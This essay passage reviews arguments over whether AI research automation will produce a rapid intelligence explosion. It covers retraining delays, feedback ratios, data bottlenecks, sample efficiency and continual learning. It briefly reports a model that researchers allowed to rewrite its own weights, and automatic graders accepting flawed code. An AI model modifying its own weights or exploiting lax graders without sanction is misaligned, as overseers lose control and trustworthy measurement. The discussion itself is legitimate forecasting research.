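Davidson replies, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that training runs can get shorter. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. It can also split the gain. In Eth and Davidson's example of a thirtyfold improvement, a factor of three goes into shorter runs and a factor of ten into a more capable model. If the first run takes two months and each later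 run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long.

But efficiency gains that a company uses to shorten training runs can't also make its models more capable. Davidson's central guess in this note is that software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, used entirely to halve the length of training runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the most extreme scenario, where a single doubling of software doubles the pace, retraining means that two doublings are needed instead of one. The objection therefore weakens the most dramatic forecasts much more than the moderate ones. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, none of the probabilities changed by more than two percentage points.

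That result assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also considered a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while runs still last 100 days. In one example, the time from automation to the point where the formula reaches infinity rose from 5 months to 16. In other settings, the time also grew by a factor of roughly three to three and a half. When runs started at 30 days, it doubled or slightly more than doubled. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if runs are still about three months long when it begins.

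Some improvements, such as better tools or more efficient ways of running a model, need no new training run, so they would allow faster progress than this conclusion suggests. But Davidson also assumes that companies can spread training over enough chips to finish it quickly. Trammell's point that some calculations must wait for earlier ones applies here, and Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if this assumption fails.

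### The delay before a gain pays off

Training is only part of the wait. A new model also has to pass its tests, go into service and help with research before it improves anything else. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats this whole interval as one delay, τ, and studies its effect separately from the strength of the feedback. The central quantity is a ratio:

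R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, but the effect dies away if R is below 1, as an infection does when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. When each doubling of software counts as an equal step in capability, R is the same as r in Davidson and Houlden's model.

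The delay has no effect on whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast a gain can grow. The growth rate can never exceed

ln(R) / τ

A gain can multiply by at most R in each period of length τ. If R is 1.2, the central estimate of r, and the delay is six months, a small gain can grow by at most 20% every six months, or 44% a year. With a delay of one month, it could grow almost ninefold in a year. Adding chips or researchers brings the growth rate closer to the ceiling but can't raise the ceiling unless it also shortens the delay or strengthens the feedback.

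Burtsev then varied a while keeping the delay at half a year, which he considers plausible. The table shows how long progress takes to reach two chosen levels of capability, labelled AGI (broad competence across important tasks) and superintelligence:

| Strength of feedback, a | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
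| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 24 years in the first row reflect expert surveys, and nobody has measured a or σ. Even in the second row, where R never reaches 1, feedback makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier. Stronger feedback shortens the second interval far more than the first, because its effects compound. R ends up below 1 in every case as the remaining improvements get harder, although a scientific breakthrough could raise it again.

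The loop also doesn't have to close within a single company. In one of Burtsev's examples, three organisations each have an R below 1 but learn so much from one another that the group's R is above 1. They get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive laboratories in another example take 6.1 years with more research effort.

*From Grind to Grasp* points out that fast progress alone does not prove self-improvement. In Burtsev's model, self-improvement could also be under way while progress looks ordinary, because a loop whose R has just passed 1 may at first speed up too little for anyone to notice.

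## The case that the outside world will set the pace

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, says AI may well automate AI research, but doubts that an AI in a data centre cut off from the economy could then cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. Forecasters who expect a software intelligence explosion usually assume instead that a system good enough to do AI research will soon be good at everything else. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A system that improved itself in isolation could do well on all its developers' tests, and appear close to superintelligence, without getting much better at the work those tests represent.

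### Why an isolated system might only appear to improve

Reed starts from the claim that models get good at what they can practise, rather than becoming more intelligent in general. The evidence is that their abilities are uneven. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, says each one takes one engineer a week and targets a single failure seen in a leading model. If practice carried over well from one task to another, developers wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time. This is a fair inference about current methods, but we can't conclude much from it about methods nobody has invented yet.

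Reed also argues that for most tasks, AI companies have nothing for a model to practise on. The internet is full of descriptions and advice, but it rarely records the steps someone took to do the job. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is the main exception, because the code people publish is the work itself. No similar archive exists for raising investment or negotiating with an armed group, and Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to write code as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

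Better algorithms could make up for the missing data, since people learn from far fewer examples than models do. Reed doubts that algorithms have improved in this respect as much as many believe, because other researchers credit much of the recent gain to better data. A deeper objection is that even a much more efficient learner needs some examples, but companies can collect them. Collecting a million recorded sales negotiations may take years, but if a model needs only a hundred, one firm could supply them in weeks.

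Reed also doubts that companies could simulate the missing practice, partly because they couldn't tell whether a model was improving at something they didn't understand. Even in programming, one of the easiest kinds of work to grade, software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a more dangerous failure. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in old records but didn't help warn doctors early. Real use exposed the mistake, although a more careful check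 of the old records could also have caught it.

Reed's other argument against simulation is an economic one that Reed associates with Friedrich Hayek. Millions of people reveal what they want through what they buy, and until they choose, the information doesn't exist anywhere for a simulator to copy. Reed gives a personal example from the board game Twilight Imperium. Plans that Reed has spent weeks preparing are typically useless five minutes into a game that takes about twelve hours, because the other players have plans of their own. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley, whom Reed credits with versions of the whole view, adds that the spread of AI may itself change which tasks need doing, so a company could struggle to prepare a model for the next task before deploying the current one.

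The market argument is convincing that no one can fully know in advance what will succeed, so an AI system would have to try things in the market. But it doesn't show how many attempts the system would need. Human entrepreneurs face the same ignorance, and some succeed after only a few attempts.

Reed considers the possibility that an AI system could leave the data centre knowing little and learn quickly afterwards. Reed asks how automated researchers would develop such a system, since they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one. Reed also quotes Bradley's warning against treating AI companies as "a black box separate from the world".

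Reed allows for some exceptions. An AI company is its own customer for programming, and for some legal and marketing work, so it can get real feedback without going outside the company. It could also build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, though this would be expensive and would still limit progress to the pace of physical work. Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and expects the world to look very different in 50 years. On this view, firms and governments that hold detailed records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise.

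### An intelligence explosion through deployment

If AI has to learn at work, deployment itself could become a source of rapid progress. Dwarkesh Patel proposed this in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to use language models for jobs such as editing transcripts, and found that they didn't improve with feedback as an employee would. He considers saved notes a poor substitute for this kind of learning, and compares them to trying to learn the saxophone by reading about another student's mistakes.

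Once a model can learn on the job, however, its copies can pool what they learn, an advantage no employee has. In a week of work, 10,000 copies would together gather almost 200 years of experience. One system could in effect learn every job in the economy and become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes how the pooling might work. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a central model, which would train on all of it in batches. The returns would diminish, because the first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal, while the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. Patel also expected continual learning to arrive in stages, with rivals copying each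 advance, so no single company would get far ahead. At the time, Patel thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

In the December essay, Patel also found it very implausible that automated researchers could solve continual learning first, since systems without a child's ability to learn would have to discover an algorithm that people had sought for most of a century. But inventors can build a machine with an ability they lack, as the programmers of chess computers showed. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, expected AI to automate its own research before it matched the best people at learning on the job, because it could compensate with far more practice and computing power. Kokotajlo replied that once AI had automated coding, faster research could produce continual learning within the same year. He gave continual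 learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032. Patel has since moved closer to the faster forecasts, but the idea of copies that learn in many jobs at once doesn't depend on a date.

### Friction outside and inside the laboratory

Patel rejects the view that AI spreads slowly because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. He argues that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, and that a model as capable as a person should be even easier to take on. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree. They treat inventing new AI methods, building useful applications and adopting those applications as separate stages, and they find speed limits at each one.

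Their main example is the self-driving car, which developed through much the same feedback loop as AlphaZero's practice against itself. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which provided better data for improving the cars. This took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. Similar limits apply wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so some of these loops may have to run separately in each organisation, and privacy rules can prevent them from sharing the results. To learn more than people already know about medicine or economic policy, an AI system would probably have to run experiments on people, and societies are unlikely to let it expand those quickly. In slides published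 by the World Bank, Narayanan says that learning from the internet is over and that AI now "needs to learn by doing."

Self-driving cars are good evidence that the world can slow a learner down, but they don't show how much of the delay came from the world and how much from the learner. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. A system that learned as quickly would have needed far fewer rounds of testing. The teenager has a head start, having already spent many years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. Still, the comparison suggests that better algorithms could have considerably shortened the cars' two decades of development.

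Adoption has often been slow too. Electric power made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In a follow-up on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement can't remove such obstacles because they lie outside the AI system. This is why they give self-improvement little space. But an AI company could still make very fast progress internally while adoption lagged. Slow adoption would hold back the system's abilities only if those abilities depend on the system being used, as Reed and Patel believe.

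AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction within the companies as well. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop that amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but expects losses at each turn of the loop to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

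One loss arises because AI agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while a good general model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Another loss comes from running many agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people could think of useful work for 300 every day, and Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. The agents are also so similar that they tend to propose the same ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Automated research might therefore yield fewer new directions than its volume suggests.

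Finally, people decide who gets the chips. Lambert estimates that the early AI-led improvements use less than $1 million of computing a day, and doubts that companies would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth to run experiments entirely alone. Lambert considers this a minor friction, and it depends on managers' choices.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Lambert doesn't measure how large the losses are. Davidson and Houlden's simulation already allows for heavy losses from parallel work, and most of its runs still show rapid progress. Progress would stay close to linear only if the losses were larger than those in the simulation, or grew as AI improved.

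### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson answers the argument about data in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which came out in September, four months after Reed's essay. He divides the possible shortages into three kinds, a scheme he credits to Bradley:

| Shortage | What is missing | When it could slow progress, in Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind the company already has, such as coding tasks of the same difficulty | Before AI can do its own research |
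| Quality | Better examples of skills the data already covers | Before AI can do its own research, and after it surpasses the best human examples |
| Coverage | Any record of a particular skill, such as operating a factory machine | Before AI can do its own research, when it invents new methods, and when it enters other jobs |

Davidson concedes that, in the first stage, companies have plenty of code but little data that demonstrates research taste. If training continues to carry over poorly between tasks, they may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job. The head of Trajectory Labs, a company that builds such environments, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts, and that rushing it would "just produce slop". So a shortage of data could delay the start of an explosion considerably, even if Davidson is right about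 what would happen next.

After that point, he doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much. Software progress doesn't depend on a growing supply of data, and researchers can use the same data in one experiment after another. The real work here is also AI research, which the company does itself, so it can see where a model fails and design practice to fix the weakness. Reed makes much the same exception for programming. Davidson thinks a lack of computing power could block an explosion, but he treats that as a separate problem.

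Davidson calls one of the remaining obstacles the "paradigm tax". Suppose a company's AI systems, working alone, have just become able to make as much progress as its human researchers would without them. The systems would probably succeed because they are fast, numerous and vastly knowledgeable, and still be poor at learning from a few examples. Current language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. They understand the Transformer, the network design they run on, because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it.

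If AI invents a replacement for the Transformer, there will be no existing collection of tutorials and programs for models to learn from. The system could be worse than a human researcher at using its own invention. Adding its research paper to the next model's training data would help only a little, because models need to see an idea in many different settings. AI could write the tutorials and programs itself, but that would take time and computing power, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. Companies could also make models better at learning from a few examples. That would remove the disadvantage, and AI might even gain an advantage, because thousands of copies can practise a new technique at once, while no person can have years of experience with it.

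One reader of the essay objected that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, which requires learning quickly from a few results. If so, an explosion may be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Davidson's notes on Forethought's newsletter partly answer this by suggesting that people would keep doing the parts of research with little data, and that AI systems working without people could get by through constant checking and testing. He admits that the parts with little data would slow progress considerably.

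The other slowdown comes when AI surpasses the best human examples. Until then, a company can improve its data by paying experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for AI to learn from. Once a system is better than any banker, it has to create better examples itself by thinking for longer, or practise on problems whose answers it can check but can't yet find. Davidson expects this to be slower than copying experts, but to work, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

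### Why a slower explosion could still accelerate

Davidson mainly argues that these delays would lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would normally take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data shortages made both stages 50% longer, they would take six months and one and a half months. The explosion would take seven and a half months instead of five, but the second stage would still be four times as fast as the first.

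The arithmetic works only if shortages lengthen each stage by roughly the same proportion. If they made the second stage six times as long, both stages would take six months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson expects the proportion to stay constant because neither stage can draw on human examples, so the lack of them slows both equally. This is reasonable for the supply of examples, but less so for the quality of the grading. The further a system moves beyond human ability, the harder it may be for people to notice that its scores have stopped reflecting real skill. Reed's argument therefore gives some reason to think the slowdown could grow.

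Davidson also considers a way progress could be faster, which is that data may gradually become harder to improve as it approaches the best human standard. Past rates of progress would then already include some of this difficulty, so progress could speed up more than those rates suggest once AI had passed the human standard. He thinks the difficulty is more likely to rise suddenly. Overall, he would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the time an explosion takes, but this is a judgement, not a measurement. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, were more cautious in July. They listed data among several possible bottlenecks, did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

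### Can AI find a good learning algorithm without the world?

Davidson accepts that just after a software intelligence explosion, an AI system would know little about most jobs. His forecast depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm trained separate networks that mastered each game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. So even if the system's existing network couldn't do a nurse's job, its learning algorithm might let a new network learn that job quickly.

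Automated researchers could look for such an algorithm by trial and error. They would develop it on mathematics and programming, then test it on a few real jobs and on very different digital tasks, such as an online game, specialised accounting software or a government computer system. They would keep revising the algorithm until it worked well on tasks it had not been designed for.

With an algorithm like that, the remaining problem would be collecting the missing records. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce more than 300 years of experience for each job in four months. Reed thinks the process would go far less smoothly. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, the first attempt to use the recordings would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would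 take more time. Such delays could add several years.

Companies might also refuse to share their data. In an example from Forethought, three firms make bread, butter and cheese, and together earn $3 a year from sandwiches. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the third firm could take $4 of that because everyone would still need it. Each firm therefore has a reason to hold out, even though all three would gain by selling together. Davidson expects many firms to accept a different deal, in which the AI company trains a model that works only for them. He thinks that in competitive industries, firms would find it hard to resist once a rival had adopted AI, and AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

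Both sides appeal to evolution. Reed says that evolution produced human learning by exposing our ancestors to a wide range of real problems. Davidson replies that those problems mostly concerned survival on the savanna, yet the same brains later coped with writing and string theory. This is impressive evidence that a learning algorithm can carry over to new tasks. But the savanna was part of the real world, with weather, animals and human rivals, so it is less clear what the example shows about moving from a simulation to reality. AlphaZero's algorithm carried over only from one board game to another. The Transformer is a better example for Davidson because it worked on both text and images, which have little in common. Even there, researchers confirmed that it worked on images by training it on images, though they didn't need to deploy it across the economy first.

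Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single algorithm will learn efficiently in every setting. They point out that language models can already learn from a few examples within a conversation, but only for a limited set of tasks.

Reed and Davidson disagree less than their titles suggest, because Davidson doesn't propose cutting the lab off from the real world completely. They disagree about whether a small sample of real tasks is enough to find and check a learning algorithm that works in the world generally. The answer may depend on the kind of work. A small sample may well be enough for preparing tax returns, since the work is mostly digital and errors show up quickly. A few trials would reveal much less about whether a system could run a company well for ten years.

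Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says that substantial transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against a speed limit set by the world. Cotra suggests another test, in which a small team builds an agent that can reliably plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan agrees that this would be very persuasive. But Cotra also says that outsiders struggle to measure transfer because they don't know what a model has already practised. An AI company could run a fairer test by keeping a whole type of work out of its training data and then measuring how much practice the model needed to learn it.

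## How much a system can learn from each observation

Slow experiments and missing records would limit an AI system much less if it learned a great deal from each observation. In 2008, two writers published opposite views, a few months apart, on how much a system could learn from each one.

### The 2008 argument

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a world where people as gifted as Einstein are a thousand times as common as in ours. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each flicker carries one bit (the answer to a single yes-or-no question). The signal stops after a month and a half. In that time it has delivered about half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo. After years of study, people have two leading theories of what it means. A second signal arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits are enough to choose between the theories. By the fifth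 signal, people can predict almost exactly what they will receive.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He accepts that learning has a limit, since on average one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But 1,000 bits could still, in principle, single out one possibility among 2^1000, which is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

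A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the apple passage is wrong, or at least misleading. One problem is that no webcam could detect the difference between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity in a falling apple. By a rough calculation, their predictions differ by about one part in a billion near the Earth's surface, which is about a nanometre over a one-metre fall. Yudkowsky said only that the system would consider Einstein's theory, perhaps while still preferring Newton's, but then the idea would come from the system's mathematics and not from the apple.

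Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, took the opposite view in *Thinkism* (2008). The title is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering an essay from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. The essay imagined a new AI system that works out how to design proteins in a few hours, orders them by courier and has basic nanotechnology within days. Kelly replied that nobody can discover how cells age by reading papers, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Collecting them, he argued, requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that fast simulations don't remove the wait, because somebody still has to check them against the real thing.

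Yudkowsky is right that existing data often contain more than people have found in them. Astronomers learned in 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain, and some searched for a hidden planet until Einstein accounted for the drift in 1915. Kelly is right that people can't choose between two theories by thinking alone if both fit all existing observations equally well. Protein folding has since provided some support for both points. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes by computation, but it learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

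Kelly also accepts that a very capable AI system could speed up discovery considerably. His argument shows that discoveries won't be instant, but not how many experiments they will take, which depends partly on how well the experiments are chosen.

### Why the choice of experiment matters

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A chemist who tests them one at a time needs about 512 tests on average. The chemist could instead mix half of the compounds together and test the mixture, which kills the bacteria only if it contains the right compound. Each such test halves the number of candidates, so ten tests are enough (2^10 = 1,024).

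The chemist can even run all ten tests on the same night. Each compound gets its own ten-digit binary number. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Together, the ten results give the number of the right compound.

Information theory explains the difference. If a test has a probability p of giving a positive result, then on average it provides

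H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A mixture of half the compounds has p = 1/2 and provides one full bit, the most that Yudkowsky's limit allows. A single compound has p = 1/1,024 and provides about 0.011 bits, because the chemist already knows that the answer will almost certainly be no.

Both methods need more tests when results are noisy. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Each test of a mixture then provides at most 0.53 bits, so the chemist needs about 19 tests on average, even with the best possible design. If 40% of results are wrong, the number rises to about 340. Testing 1,024 compounds one at a time with a 10% error rate would produce about 100 false alarms. Choosing experiments well still helps when results are noisy, but it can no longer keep the amount of work small.

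A bigger problem is often that the researcher doesn't know the candidate explanations in advance. Suppose the bacteria die only when two particular compounds act together. The ten results will still give a number, but usually that of a third compound that does nothing. Yudkowsky's ideal learner avoids this problem because it starts with every theory that a computer could run and gives the simpler ones more weight. He notes that this method, called Solomonoff induction, would need infinite computing power. A real researcher has to think of the right explanation before any test can confirm it.

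A system that is very good at choosing experiments could save a lot of time finding the change that broke a program, because the list of changes is complete and the tests are usually reliable. It would save less time in a field such as ageing research, where results are noisy and nobody has a full list of possible causes.

### How much data people and models need

Today's models are much closer to the chemist who tests one compound at a time. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, at roughly 2,000 words an hour. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times as much and perhaps close to a million times. After pretraining, Patel says, teaching a model each new skill takes examples and marking schemes from at least hundreds of human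 experts. The model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

Critics of such comparisons reply that much of the gap disappears when the comparison is fairer, partly because people bring a lot of earlier learning to any new task. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players couldn't recognise things such as ladders and spikes. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A pretrained language model also draws on earlier learning, and can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once.

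People also learn from much more than words. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from measurements on guinea pigs, that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds before the age of 12, so one retina would send about 2 × 10^15 bits in that time. Measured by storage, that is about three times as much data as the model's 40 trillion tokens of text.

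Patel replies that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, so most of that sensory data can't be what makes people capable. He also considers whether evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. He puts the human genome at about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so evolution could have passed on a good way of learning but not that much knowledge. An educated adult also doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

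Another possible explanation is size. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. Larger models do need less data, but the standard formula for training limits how much this can help. It gives a model's prediction error as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no model can avoid. When developers divide their computing power well between size and data, the second and third terms are roughly equal. An infinitely large model would have no second term, so the third could double without making the total any worse. With b at about 0.3, that happens when D falls by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. Size could therefore account for roughly a tenfold difference, not a difference of thousands. The formula describes current training methods, however, and a brain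 may follow a different one.

The fairest test would give a machine the same earlier experience as a person. Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, games and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If so, earlier experience explains only part of the gap between people and machines, though nobody yet knows how much.

Some of that remainder may be due to cost. Systems can learn more from each observation by doing more computation on it, but AI companies have had little reason to do this while fresh text was cheap. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 descendant of MuZero, learns a model of a game, practises inside that model, and goes back over old experience as its skill improves. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark in 15, though it still did very badly on some games with rare rewards.

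Poor sample efficiency matters less for common jobs because, as Patel points out, a company can train a model once, very wastefully, and recover the cost over billions of uses. It matters much more when records are scarce or each new observation takes a month. Davidson allows for this in his forecast, because he expects automated researchers to design a better learner.

### Better data or better learners

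Rapid progress in AI software doesn't necessarily mean that models are becoming better learners. Writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho guesses that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. At that rate, it would fall a millionfold in six years. Yet GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, don't differ enough in design to easily explain such a large gain. Ho suggests that better data may account for most of the gain, and that some of the rest comes from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow, but gives no exact split.

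In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that few recent changes to algorithms have had a very large effect. Meanwhile, developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and artificial text aimed at the skills they want. Some of that text comes from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation already used to train the larger model, so the full saving is smaller than it appears.

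In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Jerry Han measured the separate contributions of data and model design. They took a published model design and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12 times as much computing power, while replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 design had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

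The combined improvement that Patel and Han report, 1.57 times a year, comes to only about 15 times over six years, less than the 44 times that multiplying these two gains would give. The experiment also probably understates the value of better designs, because many of them exist to make very large training runs possible, which is of little benefit to a small run. Small models also gain more from careful filtering than large ones do, because they have less capacity to waste on poor text. The experiment covers only pretraining, while much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning.

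Even so, the result suggests that a good part of recent progress came from choosing better examples, and that the learner improved less than the overall figures imply. Self-improvement could still be fast. Ryan Greenblatt observed that automated researchers could find many data improvements by trial and error, filtering the data in different ways and comparing the resulting models. But filtering the same web pages can only help so much, so later gains would need new data, good artificial data or a better learner.

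### Keeping what was learned

A system that learns quickly from an observation also has to remember what it learned. Developers' three main options are to keep past experience in the model's context (the text it can see while working), have the model write notes, or change its weights.

Leaving experience in the context is the simplest way for a system to learn from it, and it works well. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with changing the model's weights. The researchers gave a model with 9 billion weights 109 tasks in four settings: a software project, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

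| What carried over from earlier tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight changes from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Past attempts kept in the context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The last gain is small enough that chance could explain part of it, although adding reinforcement learning helped with all four methods of choosing which attempts to keep. With past attempts in view, the model stopped looking up things it already knew, but also began submitting database answers without testing them. Reinforcement learning restored much of that testing. However, the model made 16 attempts at each task in every round of practice, so it was not learning from single observations as a person often does.

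A model's context can hold only so much text, and a longer context takes more compute to process. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) adds that models can overlook evidence far back in the text, and that they perform worse as the context grows and the reasoning becomes more complex.

Written memory saves space by keeping only the lessons. People can inspect and correct the notes, and one agent can pass them to another, as *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and Taylor (2026) tested a system that turns each episode into short rules and looks up the relevant ones later. Success rates rose as the rules accumulated, both for Mistral Large and for Claude Sonnet 5, and each model also did better with the other's rules than with none. Tablan and Taylor work for The Memory Company, so independent tests matter. In one such test, *Continual Learning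 Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found that simply keeping past experience in the context worked better than systems built to manage memory. Agents often drew too much from their latest observation or failed to reuse what they had learned.

Changing the weights could build lasting skill without filling the context, but new training can damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere compared eight continual learning methods, including some that leave the weights alone, in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). Methods that did well in one setting often failed in another:

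- When the subject changed from finance to biology, a method that rewrites the model's instructions lost almost all of its large gain in finance.
- When some facts on Wikipedia changed, a method that keeps the model close to its earlier self damaged facts that had stayed the same. Its score on those facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning coped better.
- When the model had to predict share prices from company reports, the feedback was very noisy. Reinforcement learning made the model worse, while the method that had damaged the Wikipedia facts reached about 62% accuracy on later years.

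These results come mostly from one small model, so larger ones may behave differently. But any learner faces the same conflict, because it has to change some beliefs while protecting others, and noisy feedback makes it hard to tell which are which. One experimental approach trains the model to manage its own updates. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* describes a system that writes instructions for changing its own weights. During training, it is rewarded for absorbing new material and penalised for forgetting old material.

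In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own graded answers. As Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, the model found an internal pattern that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern. Accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new mathematics problems. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks the paper could come to be seen as a major turning point. It is impressive that the system diagnosed and repaired itself, but removing a bad habit doesn't show that a model can absorb new knowledge from a few observations and keep it.

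### What would settle the question

To measure how much a system learns from each observation, researchers could keep one kind of work out of its training, then count the observations it needs to reach a fixed level of skill. This test could also narrow the dispute between Reed and Davidson. Researchers could give the same observations to people and to several generations of models, and score each task before the person or model learned from it, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did. They would also need to subtract each learner's starting ability and retest its old skills afterwards.

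The results would be more useful if researchers recorded how much computation each learner uses per observation, since a system may need fewer observations because it does more computation on each one. Researchers should also repeat the test with learners that choose their own observations, to show how far good experiment design reduces the number of observations needed when the results are noisy and nobody has supplied a list of candidates.

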